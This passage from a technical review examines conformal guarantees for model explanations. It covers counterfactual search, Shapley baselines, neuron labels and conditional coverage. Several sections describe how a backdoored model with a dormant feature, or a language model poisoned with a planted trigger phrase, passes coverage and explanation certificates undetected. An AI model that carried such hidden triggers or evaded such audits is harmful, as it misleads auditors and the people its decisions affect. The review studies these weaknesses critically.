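ConformaSight, a method for explaining conformal classifiers, also perturbs the calibration set. It shuffles one categorical feature or adds noise to one numerical feature, then recalibrates. The change in the coverage and size of the prediction sets measures the feature's importance across the whole dataset.

The sets that Löfström and colleagues (2024) call "robust explanation sets with guaranteed coverage" contain class labels, according to their own description of the algorithm. The guarantee therefore covers the correct label, provided the calibration data are unaltered. It does not apply to the feature scores, which have no target value for a set to cover. Adding noise to the calibration examples but not to the new inputs removes even the guarantee for labels. The noise usually increases the model's errors, which raises the threshold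 and makes the sets larger than necessary.

### Searching for a counterfactual

A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered input that would receive a different decision. The bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would approve the loan with one fewer missed payment. To avoid changes that lead to an uncertain prediction, the bank could limit its search to inputs whose 95% prediction set contains only "repay".

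The ordinary guarantee doesn't apply to the input that a counterfactual search returns, because that input is not a random draw from the population. Suppose prediction sets miss the true outcome 75% of the time for the 4% of applicants in a narrow strip next to the rejected region, and 2% of the time for everyone else. Overall coverage is still the guaranteed 95%. But a search for the smallest change starts in the rejected region and stops at the first acceptable input, which is in the strip. Every counterfactual could then come from there, where the sets contain the true outcome only 25% of the time.

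CONFEX, a method published in 2025, addresses this with a localised form of conformal prediction. Before the search begins, a decision tree divides the input space into regions, each with its own threshold. In the loan example, a region that matches the strip would need a much higher threshold. Prediction sets there would then include "default", and the search would have to go further to find an input whose set contains only "repay". The division into regions also makes it possible to search with mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation method.

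Calibrating each region separately restores coverage for people drawn at random from that region. It doesn't guarantee 95% coverage at the point the search selects, where coverage may be lower than the region's average. Smaller regions reduce this problem, but each one needs its own calibration examples, at least 19 for 95% coverage. The guarantee also applies only to applicants who already have the counterfactual's features. Applicants who change their circumstances to match it may repay less reliably.

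*Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) fits a regression model to a classifier's probabilities and puts a conformal interval around the regression's predictions. The interval is meant to cover the classifier's own probability, not the outcome or the true risk. Anyone with the classifier can compute that probability directly, so the interval is useful mainly because its width indicates uncertainty at each input. Choosing inputs by that width raises the same selection problem.

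### Two models with identical predictions

All these methods certify the prediction but not the explanation. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that this can hide a compromised model. Their *separation theorem* concerns certificates that depend only on the joint distribution of the inputs, the outcomes and the model's predictions at the time of certification, such as accuracy, calibration error and conformal coverage. It states that two models can agree on every such certificate, differ by any chosen amount in what the preprint calls explanation fidelity, and have very different accuracy after deployment.

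The proof constructs a pair of models with a *dormant* feature, one that is zero in all the certification data. Suppose the bank's database has a field for emergency payment holidays, which no past applicant has used. An honest model scores applicants by

3 × missed payments + 4 × debt,

and a compromised model adds 12 × payment holiday. On the certification data the extra term is always zero. The two models therefore give every applicant the same score, and no calculation based on those scores can tell them apart.

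"Fidelity" here does not mean the share of preserved predictions, as it did for sufficient sets. It compares how strongly a model responds to each feature, its sensitivity profile, with the profile of a reference model, using the cosine of the angle between the two. With the honest model as the reference, its own fidelity is 1. The profiles are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12), so the compromised model's fidelity is

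(3×3 + 4×4 + 0×12) / (5 × 13) = 0.38.

Increasing the weight on the dormant feature pushes this as close to zero as desired. If a crisis then leads some applicants to take payment holidays, the extra 12 points can reverse the decisions on their applications.

Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on a synthetic problem by adding a column of zeros to the data and giving it a weight of 8 in a compromised model. The original and compromised models made identical predictions, with a coverage of 0.882 and an accuracy of 0.824. The compromised model's fidelity was 0.19, and its accuracy fell to 0.41 when the column became active.

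### How far the theorem reaches

The proof is correct, but it shows only that such a pair exists. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant feature. The pair also does not contradict the conformal guarantee, which requires exchangeability, because exchangeability fails as soon as a field that was always zero takes another value.

The theorem's fidelity score also differs from faithfulness. An explanation that gives the compromised model the profile (3, 4, 12) describes that model perfectly, but it scores low because the model differs from the reference. Only someone who already has a trusted reference can therefore use the score to detect a problem.

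Ordinary attributions may not differ between the two models. If the baseline applicant has no payment holiday either, the dormant feature stays at zero in every set that the Shapley formula evaluates. The two models then have identical Shapley values for every applicant in the certification data, so a bank could audit thousands of these explanations without finding anything wrong.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the compromise requires access to the model's structure, such as its weights or gradients, and that nobody can certify a closed commercial model against it from its predictions alone. This holds if the auditor sees only predictions on the certification data or on inputs that resemble it. But an auditor who can submit inputs unlike that data could change the payment-holiday field from 0 to 1 and see the score jump by 12, without access to weights or gradients.

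An approximate version of the theorem allows the extra feature to vary slightly, with a standard deviation of at most ε. In the synthetic test, the coverage gap between the models stayed below 0.005 up to ε = 0.1, while the fidelity gap remained near 0.4. The gaps can differ this much because coverage depends on how much a feature moves the scores, whereas fidelity depends only on the feature's weight. In a linear model, the fidelity gap is 0.4 when the other weights have a combined length of 3 and the extra weight is 4. If the other features are independent with variance 1, an extra feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes less than 2% of the variance in the scores.

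However, the preprint's claim that the gap vanishes with ε for every certificate based on predictions is false. Using only inputs and predictions, an auditor could run a linear regression of the scores on all the features. For a linear model, this recovers the extra weight of 4 exactly for any nonzero ε. The claim is plausible for accuracy and coverage, which usually change little when the scores change little. The supplement, which the preprint cites for a full proof, proves only the exact version.

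### Certifying the explanation as well

Shakhovska and colleagues propose certifying the explanation alongside the prediction. They measure two properties of an explainer. *Faithfulness* compares the attributions with what happens to the output when one removes or perturbs features. *Instability* measures how much the attributions change between an input x and a nearby input x′:

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖,

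where E is the explainer. The upper tail of this ratio over a sample of neighbours gives one instability score for x.

Conformal prediction turns both measurements into bounds for a new input. Suppose there are 99 calibration inputs and the user accepts a total error rate of 10%. The user allots 4% to the prediction and 3% to each property of the explanation. The upper bound on instability is then the 97th smallest instability score, and the lower bound on faithfulness is the 3rd smallest faithfulness score. By the union bound, the prediction set and both bounds are all correct with probability at least 90%. The certificate is valid if coverage is high enough, the faithfulness bound is above a chosen minimum and the instability bound is below a chosen maximum.

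These bounds cover the measured scores but don't guarantee that an attribution is correct. An explainer that returned the same attributions for every input would have an instability of zero. The faithfulness test has to exclude such explainers, so the choice of test matters a good deal. For additive models and tree ensembles, Shakhovska and colleagues check that the attributions add up to the right total. This test is weak on its own because inaccurate attributions can also add up to that total.

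They call the set of conditions under which both certificates hold the *competence envelope*. To map it, they trained a classifier to predict which of 30,066 Telegram messages about the war in Ukraine would be widely forwarded. Here they measured the explanation side by *drift* (1 minus the fidelity score), with a limit of 0.20. Each trained model has only one drift value, so there are no calibration scores to rank and the conformal bounds do not apply to drift.

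A model trained on 2,400 messages from January had coverage of 0.93 in January and 0.82 in May. Drift rose from 0.13 to 0.33 when the number of training messages was reduced from 4,000 to 300. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that the two certificates fail under different conditions and that neither can replace the other. Part of this result follows from how drift is measured. Drift depends on the trained model and a fixed reference, so it is the same every month regardless of the new messages.

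They also staged an attack by planting a rare phrase in some of the widely forwarded training messages. An attacker could then add the phrase to other messages to make the model predict that those messages will spread.

| Share of those messages with the phrase | Accuracy | Coverage | Drift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.733 | 0.899 | 0.098 | 0.279 |
| 15% | 0.752 | 0.894 | 0.105 | 0.661 |
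| 35% | 0.785 | 0.896 | 0.120 | 0.768 |
| 60% | 0.823 | 0.893 | 0.150 | 0.841 |
| 80% | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.177 | 0.884 |

Coverage stays near its target and accuracy improves, because the validation messages also contain the phrase. Coverage was equally uninformative in a separate run that certified the model on clean messages. These results support the main objection that good coverage is not evidence that a model relies on sensible features.

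Drift rises with the strength of the attack, but it never reaches the limit of 0.20, so the proposed certificate would have approved even the most heavily poisoned model. That model's drift of 0.177 is about the same as that of an unpoisoned model trained on 2,400 messages in the earlier experiment. At 15%, the attack already succeeds two times in three, while drift has increased by only 0.007.

In a similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the attack succeeded almost every time once enough of the training messages contained the trigger phrase. Coverage again stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. Attributions computed on clean messages didn't reveal the phrase either, since none of those messages contained it. An auditor can list the columns that never vary in a table of loan data and test each one, but a language model has far too many possible trigger phrases to test them all.

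## Whether there is a correct explanation to cover

The conformal proof holds for any target, including a worthless one. Suppose the bank calibrates its fast explainer against a second copy of the same explainer, run with the same random seed. The copies always agree, so every nonconformity score is zero, and so is the threshold. Each interval then has zero width and 100% coverage, even if the explainer gives every applicant identical attributions.

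Neither of the usual measures of quality would reveal the problem, because the self-calibrated explainer has perfect coverage and the smallest possible sets.

A milder form of this could easily occur in practice. Suppose a slow sampling explainer is biased and gives the rejected applicant +31 for missed payments, when the exact score is +26. A regression model trained to imitate the explainer gives +30, and the threshold is 2 points, so the interval runs from +28 to +32. It contains the explainer's +31 but not the exact +26, and its narrowness shows only that the model imitates the explainer well.

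### Two exact answers for one model

Replacing the biased reference with an exact calculation removes that error, but there still isn't always a single right answer. Suppose a model predicts a parking bill by multiplying the hours parked by the hourly price. A customer parks for 10 hours at £3 an hour, so the bill is £30. One baseline is a typical customer, who parks for 4 hours at £2. Another is a commuter who parked for 10 hours last year, when the price was £1.

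| Features at the customer's own values | Bill with the typical customer as baseline (£) | Bill with last year's commuter as baseline (£) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 10 |
| hours | 20 | 10 |
| price | 12 | 30 |
| both | 30 | 30 |

With two features, each Shapley value is the average of what the feature adds when it joins first and when it joins second. Against the typical customer,

φ(hours) = ½ × (20 − 8) + ½ × (30 − 12) = 15,

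φ(price) = ½ × (12 − 8) + ½ × (30 − 20) = 7.

With last year's commuter as the baseline, hours score 0 and price scores 20. The most important feature has changed, even though the model is a single, fully known multiplication.

Suppose the car park calibrates a fast explainer separately for each baseline and gets a threshold of £2 both times. If the explainer gives hours a score of +14 against the typical customer and +1 against the commuter, the intervals run from 12 to 16 and from −1 to 3. Each contains its exact score, but the two intervals don't overlap. Intervals with 95% coverage of one target can therefore have 0% coverage of the other.

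The uniqueness theorem often used to justify Shapley values applies only after someone has chosen the value function v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of choosing v give such different results that the theorem becomes meaningless. They propose Baseline Shapley, which has its own uniqueness result but still requires the user to supply a baseline.

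Ruling out bad baselines can still leave more than one to choose from. An all-zeros baseline can mislead, as the earlier example of gender coding showed and *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) warns. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that solve physics equations, recommends against a zero baseline for quantities that cannot be zero, such as the permeability of rock. It also compares two baselines on the same problem of flow through a porous material. The attributions differ greatly, but the choice makes no meaningful difference to the measured faithfulness, so a user could not have chosen between the baselines by their faithfulness scores.

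The answer also depends on which output one explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds and its final decision can disagree on the sign of a score and on the most important feature. In the loan example, the bank rejects anyone whose risk exceeds 25%, which in the table of eight feature sets happens exactly when the set includes missed payments. Missed payments therefore score 1 and debt scores 0 when the output is the decision (1 for rejection, 0 for approval), but debt scores +13 when the output is the risk.

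### A labelled step in a failed run

Some explanations have a recorded answer. Feng and colleagues, for example, study failed runs of AI agents in which one step is labelled, and they propose several ways to build a set of consecutive steps around that step.

In the version called right filtration, a language model gives each step a suspicion score. For a labelled run, the nonconformity score is the sum of the suspicion scores from the first step through the labelled one, divided by the number of steps in the run. For a new run, the method returns the longest opening stretch whose sum, divided in the same way, is at most the calibrated threshold. If five steps have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, the divided sums are 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.32, so a threshold of 0.25 returns the first four steps.

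The totals never fall as the stretch gets longer, so the set contains the labelled step exactly when that step's own total is within the threshold. The usual coverage guarantee applies because of this equivalence, which fails for Alkhatib and Lowry's feature sets. Left filtration works backwards from the end of the run, and two-way filtration returns the steps that both directions keep.

Feng and colleagues tested these methods on Who&When, a set of 184 runs with human labels. At a target of 80%, right filtration did best, removing 31% of the steps on average, so someone debugging a run would still have to read more than two-thirds of it. It removed more on artificial runs of school mathematics problems in which most of the planted errors came early, but these results depended surprisingly little on the language model that scored the steps.

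| Scoring model | Picks the right step | Removed, agent system DyLAN | Removed, agent system MACNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 11.0% | 64% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned model | 73.1% | 65% | 63% |

Random guessing would pick the right step 11.8% of the time, so the general-purpose model's scores contain almost no information about where the error is. The sets are presumably short mainly because errors usually occur early in this dataset. Always returning the first third of a run would probably do about as well. Coverage of a real label therefore doesn't ensure that a set reflects evidence from the run it explains. When Feng and colleagues instead calibrated each step separately, the fine-tuned model removed 78% and 82% of the steps, though the steps that remained could be scattered through the run.

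The labels can also be wrong. A person may misjudge where a run failed, and a run with a planted error may have failed for another reason. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a set that covers the label 80% of the time contains the real decisive step at least 70% of the time. The guarantee drops only by the share of wrong labels, whereas a change of baseline can reduce coverage to zero.

### Labelled concepts and the logic that links them

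Concept-based models provide another kind of labelled explanation. These models first predict concepts that people can recognise, then derive an answer from them by a logical rule. For example, a model might read two handwritten digits and add them. If the model answers 9, the explanation could be that the digits are 3 and 6.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes COCOCO, a three-step method that covers the concepts and the answer together.

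1. Build a conformal set for each concept and combine them into a set of possible concept combinations. With k concepts, each set has an error rate of β/k, so that all the concepts are correct together with probability at least 1 − β.
2. Build an ordinary conformal set for the answer, with error rate α.
3. Keep only the combinations that lead to an answer in the answer set, and only the answers that follow from a combination in the concept set.

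Suppose the set for the first digit is {3, 5}, the set for the second is {4, 6}, and the answer set is {9, 10}. The four combinations sum to 7, 9, 9 and 11, so the method keeps only the pairs (3, 6) and (5, 4) and the answer 9. Repeating the third step never changes the result.

If the rule correctly links the true concepts to the true answer, the third step removes the true combination only when the answer set omits the true answer. The final concept set therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α − β. Setting both error rates to 10% guarantees 80% coverage, and a user who wants 90% has to split 10% between the two rates. The table shows results for a model called DeepProbLog with both rates at 10%, where set size is the number of concept combinations in the set.

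| Dataset | Set size before step 3 | Set size after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.30 | 2.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| RIVAL-10 (photos) | 6.33 | 5.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.06 | 53.49 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digit sums) | 100.00 | 12.13 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The X-ray result is the most useful, because a doctor can compare three combinations of findings but not 53. The method can also start from a limit on set size. When it allowed at most two answers and five combinations, the X-ray sets contained 3.57 combinations on average and covered the true one 89% of the time.

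On RIVAL-10, the rule is incomplete because dogs and horses have the same listed concepts, as do cars and trucks. This lowers the guaranteed coverage of the answer to 62%, although Bortolotti and colleagues measured 89%.

In the digit test, the set before the third step contains all 100 pairs of digits, so the concept predictions have not ruled out any. The 12 remaining pairs are those whose sum is in the answer set, so the concept set covers the true digits exactly as often as the answer set covers the true sum, 90% of the time. This coverage is good, but the explanation set can be worked out by arithmetic from the model's answer set alone.

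Bortolotti and colleagues chose this dataset because it encourages *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model reaches the right answer from the wrong concepts. If 3 and 4 always appear together in training, a model that reads each as the other still gets the sum right. For a picture of a 3 followed by a 4, the labelled concepts are (3, 4), but the model has used (4, 3). A set that contains only the labelled pair describes the picture correctly but omits the concepts the model used. Sarpong and Commey draw the same distinction for feature attributions, where agreement with human annotation measures plausibility, not faithfulness. An attribution has to be faithful to tell a loan applicant why the model rejected them.

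### The concept behind a neuron

A description of a single neuron is at least about the model. Researchers often label a neuron with the word, such as "dog", that best matches the images it responds to. They choose the word from a list of concepts by computing how similar each one is to the neuron's activity on a set of *probing* images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) replaces the single word with a set of concepts that should contain the neuron's "desired concept".

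They draw 100 new image sets from the probing images with replacement, find the best concept for each, and add concepts to the explanation set in order of frequency until they account for at least 95 runs. If "dog" wins 70 runs, "wolf" 20 and "fur" 6, the set contains those three. The guarantee assumes that the desired concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other concept's by at least a gap Δ. Let p bound the probability that one run picks the wrong concept, K be the number of runs and k(S) be the number of runs whose winner is in the set S. The stated bound is

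P( desired concept ∈ S ) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K−i), with i running from 0 to K − k(S) − 1.

This bound falls as a set accounts for more runs, which is the wrong direction, because adding a concept to a set cannot make it less likely to contain the right one. With p = 1% and 100 runs, the bound is 99.7% for a set that accounts for 95 runs, 37% for one that accounts for 99, and zero for one that accounts for all 100. The version in the paper's appendix swaps p and 1 − p, which makes the bound practically zero in all three cases.

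Correcting the formula would not be enough, because the calculation treats the runs as independent, but all 100 image sets come from the same probing images. If those images strongly favour the wrong concept, nearly every run will pick it. If this happens for 5% of probing sets, the explanation set will miss the desired concept about 5% of the time, however many runs there are. Naively refitting a model has the same weakness.

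Another theorem in the paper does lead to a valid set. It gives a margin r such that, with 95% probability, every concept's measured similarity is within r of its true similarity. When that holds, the truly best concept has a measured similarity within 2r of the highest, so the set of all concepts in that range has 95% coverage. This guarantee requires no gap between concepts. If the similarity is accuracy (the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree), then r is 2.3 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1,198 concepts.

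This set can be very large. In their simulations, Yan and colleagues treat a neuron as active on 5% of images, so a concept that never appears agrees with the neuron on the other 95%. In one setting, the matching concept has an accuracy of 96%, so nearly every rare concept would fall within 4.6 points of it and enter the set.

The published sets are much smaller. For ResNet-50, accounting for 90% of the runs takes an average of 3.1 concepts with the labelling method CLIP-Dissect and 2.1 with another, NetDissect. The 90% is a share of runs, not the share of neurons whose desired concept is in the set. Yan and colleagues do not measure coverage of a known concept. They could do so with neurons in a classifier's final layer, which each correspond to a known class and which they already use in a separate experiment.

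The desired concept also depends on the similarity measure. Suppose a neuron responds to every spaniel, half of all other dogs and nothing else. Precision is the share of activating images that show the concept, so "dog" scores 100% and "spaniel" scores less. Recall is the share of the concept's images that activate the neuron, so "spaniel" scores 100% and "dog" scores less. If the list contains only these two words, the choice of measure determines the target, much as the choice of baseline does for a Shapley value.

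### Whether a convention is enough

Defenders of conventional targets can reply that error is measurable once a convention is fixed. A price index depends on which goods statisticians put in the basket, but once they have chosen, an estimate from a few shops can be wrong by a definite amount. Similarly, a fast explainer can misestimate the Shapley value computed with a typical customer as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider it correct for attributions to change with the baseline, provided that researchers state the baseline and do not present the result as canonical. *OperatorSHAP* also recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution, and uses a separate explainer and reference for each baseline.

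This reply is sound but incomplete. It would also permit the self-calibrated explainer, since "whatever this explainer returns" is a convention too. The user therefore needs a reason independent of the explainer for wanting the reference score. A bank has such a reason if it has decided to compare every rejected applicant with a typical accepted one.

Under a stricter view, the word "coverage" would apply only to targets with labels. Most people who read that an explanation has 95% coverage will assume that a correct explanation exists and that the set probably contains it. A label from someone who has not seen the explainer's output makes this assumption more reasonable and rules out self-calibration.

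A target can be meaningful without labels, and labels do not guarantee that it is. The labelled digits can misdescribe the model, and which step in a failed run counts as decisive depends on a definition. Without any labels, anyone with the model can still check whether a feature set preserves its prediction. The explanation of the true model also has a definite value under its stated assumptions, although nobody can observe it. Requiring a coverage claim to name its target is therefore more useful than requiring labels. "95% coverage of the Shapley value against a typical accepted applicant" is an accurate claim, but "95% coverage of the correct explanation" is inaccurate because it does not specify which explanation counts as correct.

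### Evidence that could decide

Whether a named target suits a given use is partly an empirical question, and one way to investigate it is to test explainers on a model whose mechanism is known. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a telltale word in the training texts, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explainer ranks it near the top. A bank could do the same with an invented account code. If the bank's intervals covered their reference 95% of the time but usually placed the code's score near zero, the reference would be a bad target for finding such shortcuts.

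Knowing the mechanism does not settle every dispute, however. The parking model's formula is fully known, yet both sets of Shapley values are exact. The choice between them depends on what the customer wants to know. The commuter is the right baseline for explaining why the bill has risen since last year, and the typical customer is the right one for explaining why this customer pays more than other people.

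When an explanation is meant to support a decision, the bank can test which target improves that decision. It could randomly assign loan officers to see intervals for one baseline, intervals for another, or no explanation, then ask them to predict whether the model would approve an altered application. Sarpong and Commey report that studies with real users and tasks are rare, expensive and often too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% correct, the bank would need about 1,250 independent predictions in each group.

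Feng and colleagues ran a comparable test on AI agents. After a failure, they restarted the agents either from the single most suspicious step or from the first step in a conformal set. On runs with errors mostly in the middle, ordinary conformal sets restarted the agents early enough to redo the labelled step in 95% of cases, compared with 86% for the single step. However, the agents solved only 59% of the tasks with ordinary conformal sets, compared with 67% with the single step. With left filtration, they solved 68%, although they restarted early enough in only 81% of cases. There were 100 runs per dataset, so these differences in success could be due to chance, and the experiment provides no evidence that higher coverage of the label led to more recoveries.

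## Whether average coverage is enough for one explanation

Even with a well-chosen target, the coverage guarantee averages over everyone who applies, while a rejected applicant reads only one explanation. Suppose the bank puts 95% intervals around the exact score for missed payments and explains 10,000 decisions. 500 of the applicants are self-employed, and the fast explainer makes larger errors on them because its training data included few people like them.

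| Group | Applicants | Intervals that contain the exact score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 9,200 | 96.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The self-employed are 5% of the applicants and have 40% of the misses. Overall coverage is exactly on target, so checking it would not reveal this. The bank can use the 95% figure to work out how many of its intervals are wrong, but a self-employed applicant can't use it to judge how far to trust theirs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) make the same objection to average coverage in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, for applications that need a valid prediction for a given individual.

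The same applicant may also be a homeowner, and coverage among homeowners may be 97%, so the 60% figure isn't the applicant's own coverage either. Only a coverage guarantee for each exact combination of features avoids having to choose between such groups.

### Coverage at every input

Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012 that no method can usefully guarantee coverage at individual inputs without assumptions about the data. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, states the result for a numerical target and continuous features. If a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution, then at almost every input its set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), similar results hold for estimating the average or median outcome at a given input.

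A calibration set contains almost no information about any one point. Two worlds could differ only in a tiny region around the applicant's features that contains one applicant in a million. In that region, the exact score for missed payments is +26 in world A and +90 in world B. A calibration set of 999 people has at least a 99.9% chance of including nobody from the region, in which case it looks the same in both worlds.

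A method with 95% coverage at every input must include +90 for this applicant in world B for at least 95% of calibration sets. Since the method can hardly ever distinguish the two worlds, it must also include +90 in world A for at least 94.9% of calibration sets. The same argument applies to any other value. If the target can be any number, the set has to be infinitely long. The Shapley values of a risk model lie between −100 and +100 points, so the interval would have to span most of that range.

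If each feature takes only a few values, the bank could in principle calibrate each combination of values separately. But 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration examples for each, so the bank would need about 20 million exact explanations.

The argument applies only if all the method's information about the applicant comes from other people. The sampling bound described earlier avoids the problem because it evaluates the model on the applicant's own features, but its intervals are wide. The bank could also compute exact scores for self-employed applicants instead of intervals. At 17 minutes each, 500 applicants would take about six days on one processor.

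### Coverage for chosen groups

Between the overall average and the single input lies coverage for a list of groups. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, describe the whole range with one equation. Exact coverage at every input is equivalent to

E[ f(X) × (1{covered} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{covered} is 1 if the set for input X contains its target and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for the self-employed and 0 for everyone else, the equation says that coverage among the self-employed is 1 − α. If f is constant, it says only that overall coverage is 1 − α. A user can therefore choose a class of functions and require the equation for those alone. This gives the word "conditional" a precise meaning, provided that the user states the class.

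Calibrating each group separately is enough when the groups don't overlap. A random calibration set of 999 applicants contains about 50 self-employed people. The threshold for them is the 49th smallest of their 50 errors, which gives coverage of 49/51, or 96%. With so few examples, coverage varies a good deal between calibration sets, and about one set in 30 gives self-employed applicants coverage below 90%.

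Gibbs and colleagues also allow groups to overlap. In their method, an applicant's threshold is the sum of one number for each group they belong to. Quantile regression chooses these numbers. At 95% coverage it charges 0.95 for each point by which an error exceeds the threshold and 0.05 for each point by which it falls short, so the best constant threshold leaves 5% of errors above it. The fit includes the new applicant, whose error is unknown, so the method tries each possible value and keeps those that do not exceed the resulting threshold. For n calibration examples and a group that makes up a share p of the population, coverage lies between

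1 − α and 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × p).

With 999 examples and two groups, coverage for the self-employed is between 95% and 99%. With 20 groups of that size, the second term in the formula is 40 percentage points. This puts the upper limit on coverage above 100%, so the formula no longer limits how much larger the sets may be than 95% coverage requires. A randomised version gives exactly 95% in every group, but the same applicant could receive different sets on different runs.

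Coverage in each of two overlapping groups doesn't guarantee coverage for the people in both. If 5% of the self-employed are under 25 and 5% of under-25s are self-employed, coverage could be zero for young self-employed applicants and 100% for the rest of each group, and both groups would still have 95% coverage. The bank can prevent this by adding young self-employed applicants to its list of groups, but only if it thinks to do so beforehand. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) lists having to specify the class in advance as a limitation of the method, along with larger prediction sets.

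These guarantees still average over calibration sets, and the bank has only one. Duchi bounds the coverage of each group given the calibration set, for a simpler method that fits the thresholds once and reuses them for every applicant. His first bound has explicit constants, but it needs about 90 million examples to guarantee an error below 5 percentage points for a group with a 5% share. A sharper version has close to the best possible rate but contains an unspecified constant, so the bank can't use it to decide how many examples to collect.

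### Conformal Shapley intervals

Chandy and colleagues apply the approach of Gibbs and colleagues to the Shapley values of whole data sources, or modalities. They call the resulting intervals *conformal Shapley intervals*. They train the predictors on half of the data and use quantile regression on the other half to fit the intervals' lower and upper limits as smooth functions of the input. A penalty λ discourages functions that vary sharply.

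The guarantee applies to populations reweighted by functions from the same smooth class. One such function is the kernel K(x₀, x), a weight that is highest at a chosen input x₀ and falls as x moves away from it. For this choice the error term in their lemma simplifies, though they do not work it out. Coverage in the neighbourhood of x₀ is at least

1 − α − 2λw / K̄,

where w is the average width of the interval at x₀ and K̄ is the average weight across the population. (This leaves out a linear part of the fit.) For their image experiment they set λ to 0.01. If w were 0.5 and K̄ were 0.05, the loss would be 0.2, and a nominal 95% would become 75%. With half the average weight it would become 55%. The guarantee thus weakens as the neighbourhood shrinks towards a single input, as the impossibility result requires.

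The lemma also has a two-sided version, which suggests that actual coverage would be close to these figures. Gibbs and colleagues show how to estimate the shortfall for a kernel class, and in their simulated example the estimates matched the measured coverage. Chandy and colleagues report neither estimates of the shortfall nor measured coverage, although they could have measured coverage on their 500 simulated test examples.

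Their experiments mainly test whether the intervals help select modalities. In the simulation, least-squares models came close to the best result with far fewer than ten modalities. For handwritten digits, they cut each image into nine patches and treated each as a modality. Accuracy remained strong when the method picked a single patch for each image, most often the central one. These results support the selection rule, but a rule can pick useful patches even if its intervals have poor coverage.

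The third dataset has 557 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease. The task is to predict a score for cognition and memory from scans of two proteins, amyloid-β and tau, and from the thickness of the cortex measured by MRI. Chandy and colleagues test whether each of these modalities matters in subgroups defined by sex, genotype, diagnosis and education. For MRI, the p-value is 0.0002 for women and 1.00 for men, and they interpret such differences as clinically meaningful.

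The p-values are much less reliable than they look. To test the importance of MRI for women, the method sets sex to female for all 175 people in the calibration half, uses the fitted function to predict a median importance for each, and applies a t-test to these 175 predictions. But the predictions all come from the same fitted function and share its errors. If they average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, the t statistic is about 53, even if a function fitted to a new sample of patients would be below zero everywhere. The test treats the fitted function as known, so it can't establish that MRI matters more for women.

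### Weighting by distance

In *GeoXCP* (*International Journal of Geographical Information Science*), Lou, Luo and colleagues (2025) put conformal intervals around feature attributions for geographic models and adapt the width to the location instead of to a group. They report reliable explanations with calibrated uncertainty in simulations and on real data.

The weighting comes from GeoCP, their earlier method for predictions (Lou, Luo and Meng, 2024, *GeoConformal Prediction*). It gives each calibration example less weight the farther it is from the new location. The method then sorts the calibration errors from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the first error where the accumulated weight reaches the desired coverage. If four errors of 2, 3, 5 and 9 have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at one location, the 90% threshold there is 5. At a location where the weights are reversed,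 it is 9.

Lou and colleagues state the guarantee as coverage of at least 1 − α given the location. Since coordinates are continuous, no method can provide this without assumptions, and they assume that nearby examples are similar enough to be locally exchangeable. The threshold therefore reflects an average over a neighbourhood, whose size depends on a bandwidth the user picks. If a river separates two very different districts within that neighbourhood, coverage can be too low on one side and too high on the other. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatial Prediction for Nonstationary Spatial Processes* (2026) extends GeoCP to processes that change from place to place.

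The printed formula also divides all the weight among the calibration examples and leaves none for the new one. Ordinary conformal prediction accounts for the new example by using n + 1 in place of n, and the weighted form needs a similar correction. A new location is at distance zero from itself, so it has the highest weight. If that weight is 1 and the nearby calibration examples have a total weight of 12, the new example has 1/13 of the total, or 7.7%. This is more than the 5% of misses allowed, so only an infinite interval would guarantee coverage. The correction makes the most difference in thinly sampled areas, where a local interval would be most useful.

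In a test on house prices, GeoCP covered 93.67% of the prices, while a bootstrap method reached at most 81.00% after 2,000 runs. Both figures are averages over the dataset, so they don't test the claim about each location. They also measure coverage of prices, which can be observed from sales, whereas GeoXCP needs a reference attribution.

The usage example on the PyPI page for the Python package *GeoXCP* passes the explainer a trained model, inputs and coordinates, but no outcomes or reference attributions, so the reference must come from the model itself. The intervals can't show how the attributions would change with other training data, although Lou and colleagues count the training data among the sources of uncertainty. The code also needs correcting before use. It draws the calibration examples from the full dataset but takes their coordinates from the held-out fifth, and the mismatch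 would stop the program. Using the full list of coordinates would make it run, but the model would have been trained on about 80% of the calibration examples.

### From one feature to the whole explanation

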